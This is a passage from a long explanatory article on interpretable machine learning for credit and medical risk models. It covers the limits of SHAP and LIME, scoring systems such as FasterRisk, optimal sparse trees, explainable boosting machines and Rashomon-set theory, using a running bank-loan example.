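Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, which reaches this limit, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than a coin toss. The proof works like the debts example. Whatever the model does near the person, its behavior elsewhere can vary in ways that produce any attribution.

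The theorem doesn't show that completeness and linearity are incompatible, although Caraker and colleagues describe it that way. It also doesn't apply if people know enough about the model. If the applicant knew that the score was a linear function of debts, she could divide the 30 points by the 30 percentage points and get the correct slope of one. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the bank's forest, because its predictions change in steps, but such a model could mislead her in the same way.

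A worst-case result could still be harmless if real models rarely behaved like the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They asked whether attributions could show which direction to change a feature, and whether the model was sensitive to it, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and a version of LIME without bins sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably, and no method did well on images. The experiments used only neural networks, so they don't show how often SHAP would mislead people about a forest.

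The best defence of SHAP is that it was never meant to answer these questions. It divides the difference between a prediction and a reference among the features, and does not measure how the prediction responds to a small change. But people do use it for such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry requirements did not change the treatment's apparent effect on survival. A zero can also mean that opposite effects cancel out, as for "bad" in the toy sentiment model.

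Direct queries are still available. To find out whether paying off debts would help, the applicant can submit the application with debts of 45% and look at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues also give a guarantee for a harder question, whether changing a feature within a range of width *δ* ever changes the output by at least *ε*. It requires a limit *L* on how fast the output can change. The narrowest spike of height *ε* is then 2*ε*/*L* wide, so a random query has a chance of 2*ε*/(*Lδ*) of landing on it. After *n* queries, the chance of detecting it is

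1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

Suppose a score can change by at most two points per percentage point of debts, and the group is looking for a one-point change within a range of ten percentage points. Each query then has a 10% chance of finding it, and thirty queries together have a 96% chance. The test has no false positives. In one of the researchers' examples, testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Questions about one or two features therefore take few queries to answer, but checking whether any combination of changes matters soon becomes impractical as features are added.

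### The model is not the world

Even a perfect explanation of the forest would show only how it predicts defaults, not what causes them. Suppose the explanation correctly shows that late payments raise the score. The bank might then offer automatic payments to reduce defaults. But if people pay late because they have lost their jobs, automatic payments would reduce late payments without changing the job losses behind the defaults.

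Attributions can mislead even someone who only wants to know which features go with which outcomes. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, such as which features of a smartphone customers prefer.

One study tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data in which each feature had a known, constant effect on the outcome. Both methods often failed to recover even the direction of the effects, and they did worse with more features. This happened even when the features were independent and the black box predicted well.

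The points table shows one reason. Maria's two late payments had a Shapley value of +30, measured against an average of half a late payment. An applicant with none would get −10 because he has fewer than average. A researcher who took the minus sign for the direction of the effect would conclude that late payments lower the applicant's risk. Dividing each value by the difference from the average solves the problem here, since 30/1.5 and −10/−0.5 both give 20. Ragodos and colleagues found that this correction helps in general but doesn't remove the errors. They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

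"Important in the data" can mean several things. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three measures of a feature's importance: how well it predicts alone, how much it adds once all the other features are available, and its average contribution over all subsets of features. In the example with debts and repayments, debts alone predict as well as both features together, but they add nothing if the bank already knows the repayments, and their average contribution is half of the total. If a study reports only one of these measures, the same feature can look essential or useless depending on which one.

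In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, published a larger test in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank's staff blog that gives their own views rather than the Bank's. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In one, the features were independent. In the other, most were weakly correlated, with a median correlation of about 0.20, and a few were strongly correlated. The outcome was always a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network, then ranked the features using SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times and compared the rankings with the true weights.

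The rankings agreed almost perfectly with the weights when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement, and some runs had a negative correlation. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

The two tests measured different things, so their results for independent features don't conflict. Ragodos and colleagues looked at explanations of single predictions, where a feature's sign depends on how the person compares with the average. A ranking of features by overall influence doesn't have that problem.

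Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. Their results don't quite establish that, because they compared the explanations with the weights that generated the data, and a trained model may have learned different weights. Models A and B predict equally well with opposite weights for debts, so a faithful explanation of at least one of them would fail this test. A low score could mean that the explanation misdescribed the model, that the model had learned other weights, or both. Comparing each explanation with the trained model's own behaviour would separate these two causes. The test still gives reason to doubt that a SHAP chart can show what causes defaults.

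Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features and explaining each group as a whole. In the debts example, debts and repayments then always change together, so the group's share is +10 for both models, no matter how the method fills in absent features. Grouping loses the separate detail about each feature, but no data on real applicants could have supplied it. Defining the groups is harder with hundreds of overlapping features, and the researchers admit it can become a research project in itself. They also recommend asking what the model would do if particular inputs changed, the direct approach that the impossibility theorem does not rule out.

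## What does a small interpretable model look like, and how is it fitted?

The bank could avoid most of these problems by using a model that people can understand without querying it. For tabular data, the usual candidates are scoring systems, which add up whole-number points; sparse decision trees and rule lists, which apply a few yes-or-no tests; and additive models, which add up curves.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, describe the fitting of all of them as one problem:

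minimise (average loss on the training data) + *C* × (penalty for being hard to read)

The penalty might count the rows in a points table or the end points of a tree, and *C* sets how much accuracy the bank will give up to have one fewer row or end point. The bank can also set hard limits, such as a maximum of seven rows, or require that more late payments never lower the predicted risk.

### Scoring systems

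In the 1920s Ernest Burgess gave American prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole. Doctors use similar scores. CHADS₂, whose name abbreviates its factors and their points, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Patients get one point each for heart failure, hypertension, an age of 75 or more and diabetes, and two for a past stroke.

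People built most of these scores by hand. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, fitted theirs to data by computer. This one predicts loan defaults in a dataset that FICO released for a competition in 2018:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| A lender checked the file within the past month, or the date is missing | +2 |
| The date of the last check is missing | −4 |
| Card balances are at most 37% of the credit limits | −2 |
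| The external risk estimate is at most 78 | +2 |
| The external risk estimate is at most 70 | +2 |
| The accounts are at most 60 months old on average | +2 |
| At most 85% of accounts have never been overdue | +2 |

| Score | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default, rounded | 8% | 15% | 26% | 41% | 59% | 74% | 85% | 92% |

Suppose a lender last checked Maria's file four months ago. She uses half of her card limits, her external risk estimate is 74, her accounts are 80 months old on average, and 80% of them have never been overdue. She gets 2 points for the risk estimate and 2 for the overdue accounts, and this total of 4 points means a risk of about 59%. If she paid her cards down to 37% of their limits, her total would fall to 2 points and her risk to about 41%.

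The second table comes from the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score + *w*₀) / *m*))

where *w*₀ is −3 and *m* is about 2.87. Every two points therefore roughly double the odds of default.

A reader can check the scoring rules as well as the sum. An applicant whose last check has no date gets +2 and −4, so she looks safer than an otherwise identical applicant whose file a lender checked four months ago, and a loan officer might well ask why. Someone else calculates the external risk estimate, so up to four of the points depend on a number that may itself come from a black box.

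Rudin, Chen and colleagues cite the finding that people can handle about seven things at once, which is a reasonable limit for a score that doctors have to memorise. A clerk with a printed form could manage more rows. Even a longer table needs a separate row for the combination if late payments should count more for people with heavy debts. Scoring systems are also awkward when there are more than two possible outcomes.

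### Why rounding is not enough

Liu and colleagues look for the points that minimise the logistic loss:

Σ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢ* × (*score* of loan *i* + *w*₀) / *m*))

Here *yᵢ* is 1 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan. The table may have at most *k* rows, and the points must be whole numbers from −5 to 5. With 50 yes-or-no features to choose from and five rows, there are about 212 billion possible tables. The problem is NP-hard, which means that every known method that works for every case can take a time that grows explosively with the size of the problem.

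Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is a quick way to get a small model, but it can change the scores substantially. Rudin, Chen and colleagues give the example of weights that begin 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25 and continue with smaller ones. Rounding leaves 5, 6 and zeros. If sixteen features with weights of about 0.25 apply to one person, rounding removes 4 points from that person's score, almost as much as either of the large weights adds. The lasso can reduce the number of features before rounding, but a penalty strong enough to leave only a few also shrinks their weights.

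An earlier method, RiskSLIM, searches for the best whole-number points directly. Hospitals use one of its models, 2HELPS2B, to help decide on treatment for critically ill patients. But when Liu and colleagues gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes on the FICO data, it could not finish the search for any model with more than one feature.

Their own method, FasterRisk, takes three steps:

1. It adds features one at a time, keeping the ten best combinations at each size, and fits weights that need not be whole numbers.
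2. It swaps single features in the best model for others and keeps the alternatives that fit almost as well.
3. It multiplies each model's weights by up to twenty different numbers, rounds the results and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

The third step helps because rounding changes larger numbers proportionally less. Weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83 and 0.47 round to 1, 1, 1 and 0. Multiplied by three, they can become 4, 3, 2 and 1, which keeps their proportions much better. The risk formula divides by the same multiplier, so the reader sees only the whole numbers. FasterRisk also rounds the weights one by one, so that each rounding can offset earlier errors.

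FasterRisk finishes within minutes, but it doesn't prove its table is the best. The first step assumes that a good five-row table contains a good four-row table, which may not be true. Liu and colleagues do prove a limit on how much the rounding can increase the loss.

The method returns many tables instead of one. On data from a bank's telephone marketing campaign, the training losses of the twelve best tables differed by less than 0.3%. Two had exactly the same loss, though one subtracted 5 points if an employment indicator was above 5,100 and the other added 5 if the employment variation rate was below −1. The data gave no reason to prefer either table, so someone who knows the business has to choose.

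### Sparse trees and rule lists

The bank's original points table can also take the form of a rule list:

1. If the applicant has three or more late payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if she has one or none, approve.
3. Otherwise, if her debts exceed 40% of her income, refuse.
4. Otherwise, if her oldest account is more than ten years old, approve.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

The list makes the same decision as the table for every applicant. Maria has two late payments and debts of 50%, so the bank refuses her under the third rule and the last two don't apply. The list also shows more clearly than the table that debts matter only for people with exactly two late payments. But it has no score, so the bank can no longer tell a narrow refusal from a clear one.

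A rule list is a decision tree in which at least one answer to each question ends the matter. In a general tree, both answers may lead to further questions. The end points are called leaves, and a sparse tree has few of them. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, fit trees by minimising

(share of training cases that the tree gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of leaves)

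If *λ* is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases, or 80 of the bank's 8,000 training loans.

Most tree algorithms, including the widely used CART, are greedy. They choose the question that most improves the predictions immediately, split the data by the answer, and repeat, without revising earlier choices. Later pruning can only remove branches. Suppose borrowers fall into four groups of equal size, according to whether their income is regular or irregular and whether their repayments are fixed or flexible. Those with irregular incomes and fixed repayments default, as do those with regular incomes and flexible repayments. The other two groups repay. In each group that defaults, 60% applied by phone, compared with 40% in each group that repays.

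| Tree | Errors | Leaves | Objective with *λ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 50% | 1 | 0.51 |
| Applied by phone? | 40% | 2 | 0.42 |
| Regular income? Then: fixed repayments? | 0% | 4 | 0.04 |

A greedy algorithm splits on the phone question first, because splitting on income or repayments alone doesn't reduce the errors at all. Neither split helps by itself after that either, so if the algorithm only accepts splits that reduce errors immediately, it stops at a 40% error rate and misses the perfect tree, which has only two more leaves.

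This example is artificial. Rudin, Chen and colleagues compare the two approaches on Monk 2, a classic test dataset that is also artificial. CART's tree had 16 leaves and correctly classified 76% of the training cases and 69% of the test cases. An optimal tree with 9 leaves correctly classified 81% and 73%. The gap may be much smaller on real data, but someone who has only the greedy tree can't tell how large it is.

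### How a search can prove that a tree is the best

GOSDT, the algorithm of Lin and colleagues, uses branch and bound to avoid checking every tree. It keeps track of the best complete tree found so far. For each unfinished tree, it works out the lowest objective that any completion could reach. If that is no lower than the best complete tree's objective, it discards the unfinished tree and all its completions.

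Say the best tree so far has an objective of 0.20. An unfinished tree has one final leaf that misclassifies 18% of all loans, and any completion will have at least three leaves. Even if the other leaves made no mistakes, the objective would be at least 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21. GOSDT can therefore rule out every completion of this tree, perhaps millions of them, after a single addition.

If two borrowers have identical records but only one defaulted, every tree gets at least one of them wrong, which tightens the bounds further. GOSDT also solves each group of borrowers only once and reuses the answer when different questions lead to the same group. For example, asking about late payments and then debts produces the same four groups as asking in the reverse order. *Branches* (2024), which presents a rival search method, explains that GOSDT works first on the branch with the most promising bound.

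The search ends when no remaining tree could have a lower objective than the best tree found so far. If the bank stops early, it still learns how much better another tree could be. For example, if its tree has an objective of 0.20 and no other tree can get below 0.19, a better tree could lower the objective by at most 0.01.

The proof covers only the training data, the chosen *λ* and the yes-or-no questions available to the search. It doesn't show that the tree is the best for next year's applicants. Continuous features are a particular difficulty because they allow so many questions. If 8,000 borrowers all have different debts, there are 7,999 places to divide them. Some methods save time by never making a split between neighbouring borrowers with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues built a dataset on which this shortcut lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

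A reader can easily check a tree's prediction by following a path of six questions, but the whole tree is harder to read because six levels allow up to 64 leaves. Billa and colleagues set six as the maximum depth in their benchmark because deeper trees are too large to interpret. Trees handle complicated combinations of categories well, but they are an inefficient way to represent sums. A tree could need 1,024 leaves to reproduce every score from a ten-row points table with a different number of points in each row. A tree also has to approximate a gradual rise in risk with a series of steps.

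### Additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own curve:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *fₚ*(*xₚ*)

For loans, E[*y*] is the probability of default, and *g* converts it to log odds so that the contributions can add up to any number. *β*₀ is the starting value, and *f*₁ might be the curve for late payments. If every curve changes only in a few whole-number steps, the model is a scoring system.

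The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, is a GAM that *InterpretML* (2019) introduced as part of a software package. It builds the curves from many small decision trees:

1. Start with a constant prediction.
2. Fit a shallow tree to the remaining errors, using late payments alone.
3. Add a small fraction of that tree's output to the curve for late payments.
4. Do the same for debts, using the updated errors, and then for account age.
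5. Go back to late payments and repeat the cycle many times.
6. Add up all the trees for each feature to get its curve.

The EBM repeats the training on random subsamples and averages the results. It can then search for pairs of features that matter in combination and add a term *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) for each, which a reader can view as a heat map. Because the curves come from trees, they are step functions and can contain sudden jumps. Some jumps are noise, but smoothing them all away can hide real effects, such as the jump in mortality around retirement age that Rudin, Chen and colleagues mention.

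The reader can see exactly what each feature contributes to a prediction, but the data may not have determined each contribution. In the earlier example with debts and repayments, half of the applicants were low on both and had a 10% risk of default, while the other half were high on both and had a 30% risk. Suppose, for simplicity, that the contributions add up to the risk itself. The average risk is 20%, so the two curves together have to subtract 10 points for the first group and add 10 for the second.

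If the EBM added each tree in full, debts, which come first, would get all 10 points and repayments none. If it adds only 1% of each tree, debts get 0.1 points, then repayments get 0.099, then debts get about 0.098 more, and so on, until debts have 5.03 points and repayments 4.97. *InterpretML* recommends such small steps so that the order of the features doesn't matter, and in this example it barely does. But the nearly equal split is a result of the procedure, since Models A and B divided the same 10 points quite differently and predicted just as well for every real applicant.

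So correlated features cause problems for readable models too, as they did for Shapley values. The advantage of the EBM is that its curves are the model. If an applicant has the high debts of one group and the low repayments of the other, the curves give the model's actual prediction for her, 20 + 5.03 − 4.97, or about 20%, but they aren't good evidence of how risky she is.

An EBM can also have too many terms to read. A model with 50 features has 50 curves and 1,225 possible pairs. Even if the EBM keeps only 100 of the pairs, few readers will study all 150 charts carefully. A reader could still list the largest contributions to one prediction, but that list is a partial summary, much like a SHAP chart, although its numbers are exact. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) also points out that an expert may find no justification for some of an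 EBM's terms. It proposes fitting the full model first, then letting experts remove or add terms, even if the result is less accurate.

GAMs leave out combinations of three or more features. If late payments mattered only for borrowers with heavy debts and new accounts, curves for single features and terms for pairs could only approximate the pattern. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that EBMs can include three-way terms, but that the charts of the whole model don't display them. If a bank used these terms, people reading the charts would miss part of its model.

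### What the fitting costs

The restrictions that make a model small also make it slow to fit. With whole-number points or a limit on leaves, a computer has to search through separate alternatives, whereas it can fit an EBM by gradually improving the curves, because their number doesn't have to be kept down. In 2021, Rudin, Chen and colleagues reported that the best methods for optimal trees could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes, while scoring-system methods such as RiskSLIM needed up to an hour for problems of similar size. Adding cases slows fitting only a little, and GOSDT can handle tens of thousands, but adding features slows it much more because the time can grow exponentially with their number.

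Billa and colleagues call this extra training time an "interpretability tax". In their 2026 benchmark, GOSDT took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary greedy tree. Its trees were much smaller, though very slightly less accurate overall. EBMs were also slower than the simplest methods, and IGANN, an additive model that learns its curves with neural networks, was the slowest. Each method ran on a single processor core without a graphics card, which put IGANN at a disadvantage.

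The name "tax" is a little misleading. The benchmark compared interpretable methods only with one another, so it doesn't show that a small tree takes longer to train than a large forest or a neural network. The final training runs also had a limit of five minutes. That wait would be no problem for a bank that updates its model once a month, but an analyst trying twenty versions in an afternoon would notice it.

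A black box can shorten the search. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) trains an ensemble of small trees, then uses it to make guesses that guide GOSDT. On the COMPAS and FICO data, this generally reached the same accuracy faster than a commercial program for optimal trees.

Staff time may cost more than computing time. Rudin, Chen and colleagues say that anyone who builds an interpretable model invariably discovers problems in the data, and fixing them delays the model's use. A team with a black box might finish sooner because it never noticed the problems.

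### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known problem of this kind appeared in an additive model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma patients in the hospital records did do better than the others. According to Rudin, Chen and colleagues' summary of the case, this was probably because doctors knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and gave these patients better care.

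The prediction would be accurate as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients the same way. But a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home might deny asthma patients the care that had kept earlier ones alive. Test accuracy would not reveal this danger, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients.

An additive model makes the problem easy to find and, at least mechanically, easy to fix. Suppose asthma contributes −0.3 to a patient's log odds and everything else adds up to −2.0, for a total of −2.3, or a risk of 9.1%. A doctor who thinks the asthma term is dangerous can set it to zero, which raises the risk to 11.9%, or make it positive. Predictions for patients without asthma stay the same. A forest has no single number for asthma to edit.

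Choosing the new number is harder. The records don't show how asthma patients would have done with ordinary care, so the doctor has to rely on medical knowledge or other data. The edited model may also score worse on the old test patients even if it is safer to use. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could bring the problem back, because another column, such as asthma medicine, could take on the same negative contribution.

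Someone has to notice the odd term first. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the risk will be suspicious, but would probably not question a misleading effect that matches expectations. The points for card balances in the FICO table look sensible, and they show how Maria could lower her score. But the table doesn't show whether paying down her cards would make her less likely to default, because that depends on why people with low balances repay their loans.

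## Under what conditions does a small model match a black box?

A forest can express patterns that a points table cannot, which can make its predictions more accurate. But the bank needs more data to find a good forest than to find a good points table, and it has only 8,000 loans to learn from. Which model predicts better depends on which of these effects is larger.

### Two kinds of avoidable error

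The true risk of a trained model has three parts:

true risk = unavoidable error + approximation error + estimation error

The unavoidable error comes from label noise, the randomness in outcomes that the recorded features cannot explain. For example, a borrower may lose her job after getting the loan. The approximation error is how much the error of the best model in the hypothesis space exceeds the unavoidable error. The estimation error is how much worse the bank's trained model is than that best model, which the bank could identify for certain only with unlimited data.

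Suppose the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of loans. The parts might then add up like this:

| | Unavoidable | Approximation | Estimation | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 8,000 loans | 12% | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| Points table, 8,000 loans | 12% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 15% |
| Forest, 800,000 loans | 12% | 1% | 0.2% | 13.2% |
| Points table, 800,000 loans | 12% | 2.5% | 0.05% | 14.55% |

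A small model matches a black box when its lower estimation error offsets its higher approximation error. With 8,000 loans, the points table loses 1.5 points because it is less expressive, but regains them because the bank can fit it more reliably. With 800,000 loans, the forest is ahead by 1.35 points.

For a hypothesis space with a finite number |*F*| of models, learning theory gives a rough idea of the estimation error. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − *ε* no model's empirical risk differs from its true risk by more than

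√[ (log |*F*| + log(2/*ε*)) / (2*n*) ]

where log is the natural logarithm. With 50 yes-or-no features there are about 212 billion five-row points tables. For 8,000 loans and an *ε* of 5%, the formula gives 4.3 percentage points. There are about 10²⁵⁴ decision trees with seven full levels of questions about the same features, and for them it gives 19 points.

*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) proves a bound of the same kind for its own points tables. The bound depends on the number of possible tables only through its logarithm, so allowing somewhat richer tables loosens it only slightly. For example, if a table has ten features and the bank allows between −10 and 10 points for each instead of between −5 and 5, there are over 600 times as many possible tables, but the margin in the formula widens by only about a tenth.

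These margins are worst cases, and large models often do much better. *Are all models wrong?* (2025) notes that models with no errors on their training data can often predict new cases accurately, contrary to what the older bounds suggest. The points table's advantage may therefore be smaller than the formulas imply. The paper also gives evidence that, without assumptions about where the data come from, it is hard to put an upper limit on the estimation error of a very complex hypothesis space. The bank can measure each model's total error, but it cannot easily tell how much of the forest's error more data would remove.

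### The set of good models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into a measurement. For a hypothesis space *F* and a margin *θ*, the Rashomon set is

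{ *f* in *F* such that *L̂*(*f*) ≤ *L̂*(*f̂*) + *θ* }

Here *L̂* is the empirical risk and *f̂* is the model with the lowest one. The Rashomon ratio is

(size of the Rashomon set) / (size of *F*)

Suppose the bank considers 100,000 points tables and the best one gets 15% of the training loans wrong. If 1,000 of the tables get no more than 16% wrong, the Rashomon ratio at a margin of one percentage point is 1%. The *true* Rashomon set is defined the same way, but with the true risk *L* in place of *L̂* and a margin *γ*. Nobody can compute it, because it depends on applicants the bank hasn't seen.

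If the space contains infinitely many models, size means volume, and the result depends on how the researcher measures volume. A linear model that includes age in both years and days can split the same effect between them in infinitely many ways, which changes the measured size without changing any predictions. Semenova and colleagues therefore also define a version of the measure that counts distinct sets of predictions instead of distinct models.

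The TreeFARMS algorithm can list the whole Rashomon set for small decision trees. It discards fewer unfinished trees than GOSDT because it must keep any that could still lead to a tree within the chosen margin of the best one. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now also produce complete Rashomon sets for generalized additive models, but only partial samples for rule lists and neural networks. With a full list, the bank could pick a good tree that ignores age, or one in which more late payments never help an applicant.

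Breiman believed that accuracy usually requires complexity, and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this belief does not fit his own discovery that there can be many good models, because some of them are probably simple. She suspects that Breiman saw a conflict because his simple models were linear models and CART trees. A linear model has to change the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, while an additive model can let the risk fall and then level off.

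"Probably simple" still needs an argument. A thousand good models could all be complicated.

### If one simple model is good

Semenova and colleagues begin by assuming that a good simple model exists. Let *F*₂ be a complex hypothesis space and *F*₁ a simpler part of it. For example, *F*₂ could contain linear models with any weights, and *F*₁ only those with a few whole-number weights. Let *f*₂\* be the complex model with the lowest true risk, and *f̂*₁ the simple model with the lowest training error. If at least one simple model is in the true Rashomon set of *F*₂, then with probability at least 1 − *ε*,

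*L*(*f*₂\*) − *b*√[ (log |*F*₁| + log(2/*ε*)) / (2*n*) ] ≤ *L̂*(*f̂*₁) ≤ *L*(*f*₂\*) + *γ* + *b*√[ log(1/*ε*) / (2*n*) ]

where *b* is the largest possible loss.

The right-hand side holds because the theorem assumes that some simple model has a true risk at most *γ* above that of the best complex model. By chance, this model's error on the training sample may be slightly higher than its true risk, which accounts for the square root. The simple model with the lowest training error does at least as well on that sample, so the same limit applies to it.

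The left-hand side allows for luck. No simple model has a lower true error than *f*₂\*, because *F*₂ contains all the simple models. But when the bank chooses the model with the lowest training error among many simple models, that error is likely to be lower than the model's true error. The gap can grow with the number of models the bank chooses from, which is why |*F*₁| appears only on this side.

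With 10,000 simple models, 1,000 loans, a maximum loss of 1 and an *ε* of 5%, the training error of the best simple model lies between 0.080 below the true risk of the best complex model and *γ* + 0.039 above it. If that true risk is 15% and *γ* is one percentage point, the training error lies between 7.0% and 19.9%.

The formula does not depend on the size of *F*₂, so the bank can compare its model with the best one in an enormous space, using an allowance based only on the small space it searches. However, the range describes training error, so predictions for new applicants need a further allowance. Adding the 8.0 points again guarantees an error of at most about 28%. With 8,000 loans, the limit is about 20%, which still would not rule out the points table having 80% accuracy when the forest has 85%.

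The assumption is a bigger problem than the loose numbers. It nearly assumes the conclusion, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check it. If the bank tests a fixed table on 2,000 held-back loans, there is at most a 0.2% chance that the table's true risk is more than four percentage points above its measured error. But the assumption compares the table with the best possible complex model, whose true risk nobody knows.

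### How likely is a good simple model?

Semenova and colleagues also consider an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a randomly chosen model has a 99% chance of not being good, so the chance that none of 526 random models is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. Getting that chance equally low takes 104 random models if 5% are good, and 5,156 if only 0.1% are good.

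The calculation can also run the other way. For a random sample of |*F*₁| models to contain a good one with probability at least 1 − *ε*, it is enough that

Rashomon ratio ≥ 1 − *ε*^(1/|*F*₁|)

For 1,000 simple models and an *ε* of 0.5%, the ratio has to be about 0.53%. (The paper also prints a threshold of about 0.000005% for 1,000 models, but this does not follow from the formula.)

*On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) instead uses the ratio to argue that learning needs less training when many models are good. At a ratio of 1%, someone who tried models at random would need 100 attempts on average to find a good one. The argument depends heavily on random choice, but readable models are not a random sample and could all lie in a part of the space with no good models.

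A third theorem replaces random sampling with two conditions. The loss must be Lipschitz, which means that if two models differ by a distance *δ*, their losses differ by at most *K* × *δ* for some fixed *K*. Every good complex model must also have a simple model within *δ* of it. If the Rashomon set is packed with as many non-overlapping balls of radius *δ* as will fit, each ball contains a different simple model. A set with room for fifty balls therefore contains at least fifty simple models. If a ball extends past the edge of the set, its simple model may miss the margin, but by no more than *K* × *δ*.

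The usual count of wrong decisions does not meet the first condition, because moving an applicant's score from 39.9 to 40 barely changes the model but can turn a correct approval into a wrong refusal. Smoother losses for predicted probabilities can meet it, such as the logistic loss if the scores stay within limits.

Whether the second condition holds depends on the shape of the pattern and the number of features. Suppose a model approximates a smooth function by assigning one constant risk to each region of a fixed grid. The usual upper bound on its error is proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*), where *N* is the number of regions and *d* the number of features. Halving that bound takes eight times as many regions with three features, but about a million times as many with twenty.

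If its regions can have any shape, a model with ten constant values can come within 0.05 everywhere of any black box that predicts a risk between 0 and 1. But one of those regions might be "all applicants to whom the forest gives a risk between 20% and 30%", and nobody could tell which applicants are in it without running the forest.

The word "simple" causes the same trouble in the theorems, where a simple hypothesis space is one with few models or little flexibility. A space of ten forests that the bank fixed in advance would be very simple in this sense, even if each forest had 500 trees. Points tables with few rows and small whole numbers are simple in this sense and also easy for a person to understand, but the theorems guarantee only mathematical simplicity.

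In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) ask when a small tree can imitate a given classifier. Suppose a black box approves the cases inside a circle on a chart of two features. If the tree can test only the horizontal position, it can't imitate the black box closely. If it can test which side of any straight line a case lies on, it can get as close as anyone wants, but the number of tests it needs can grow without limit as cases crowd around the circle's edge. If no cases fall in a narrow band around that edge, a polygon drawn inside the band separates the approved cases from the rest perfectly, so the same number of tests is enough for any such data.

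Bressan and colleagues prove that only three outcomes are possible when the questions permitted in the tree come from a sufficiently simple family. Either there are some kinds of data for which no tree can get arbitrarily close to the pattern, or trees can always get arbitrarily close but there is no general limit on their depth, or one fixed depth is enough for every dataset and every level of accuracy. The third outcome is encouraging, though a tree of that depth may still be too large to read. Bressan and colleagues do not consider how much data or computing it takes to find the tree. Banks also tend to have many applicants close to the cut-off, so they can't count on an empty band around it.

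### A test on 38 datasets

Since most of these conditions are hard to verify, Semenova and colleagues tested whether the theory's consequences show up in real data. They used 38 classification datasets, most with 15 to 25 features. On each, they trained logistic regression, CART, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and support vector machines (which draw a flexible boundary between the classes).

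They could not measure the Rashomon ratio across all five hypothesis spaces, so they estimated it for decision trees with seven levels. For each training split, they sampled 250,000 trees, favoring those in which each leaf predicts the most common outcome among the data that reach it, and corrected the estimate for this uneven sampling. They counted a tree as good if its error was within five percentage points of the lowest error any of the five algorithms achieved.

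Across the 38 datasets, whenever the ratio was large, the training accuracies of the five algorithms were within about five points of one another, and each algorithm did about as well on new cases as in training. When the ratio was small, the algorithms differed widely on some datasets but not on others.

This suggests that if a bank runs several standard algorithms, which is quick, and their scores are similar, it has some reason to spend time looking for an interpretable model. Semenova and colleagues warn that similar scores do not prove that the ratio is large. They recommend checking that the algorithms produced different models, for instance by counting the cases on which their predictions disagree.

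The rule is more useful when only complicated models have tied so far. If logistic regression or CART ties with the forest, the bank already has a fairly simple model and doesn't need a theory to infer that one exists.

A margin of five points is also generous. The experiment would treat 80% and 85% as similar, but the bank wants to know whether it must give up that difference to use a points table instead of the forest. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which random forests beat the best transparent method by less than five points on average. A gap of that size falls within the margin, but a bank or a hospital might care about it.

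The measured ratios were tiny. The researchers called a ratio large if it was about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent, which means that at most about one tree in 10³⁹ was good. A random sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ trees to have a 99.5% chance of including a good one. The random-sample theorem therefore explains the idea but cannot account for the results.

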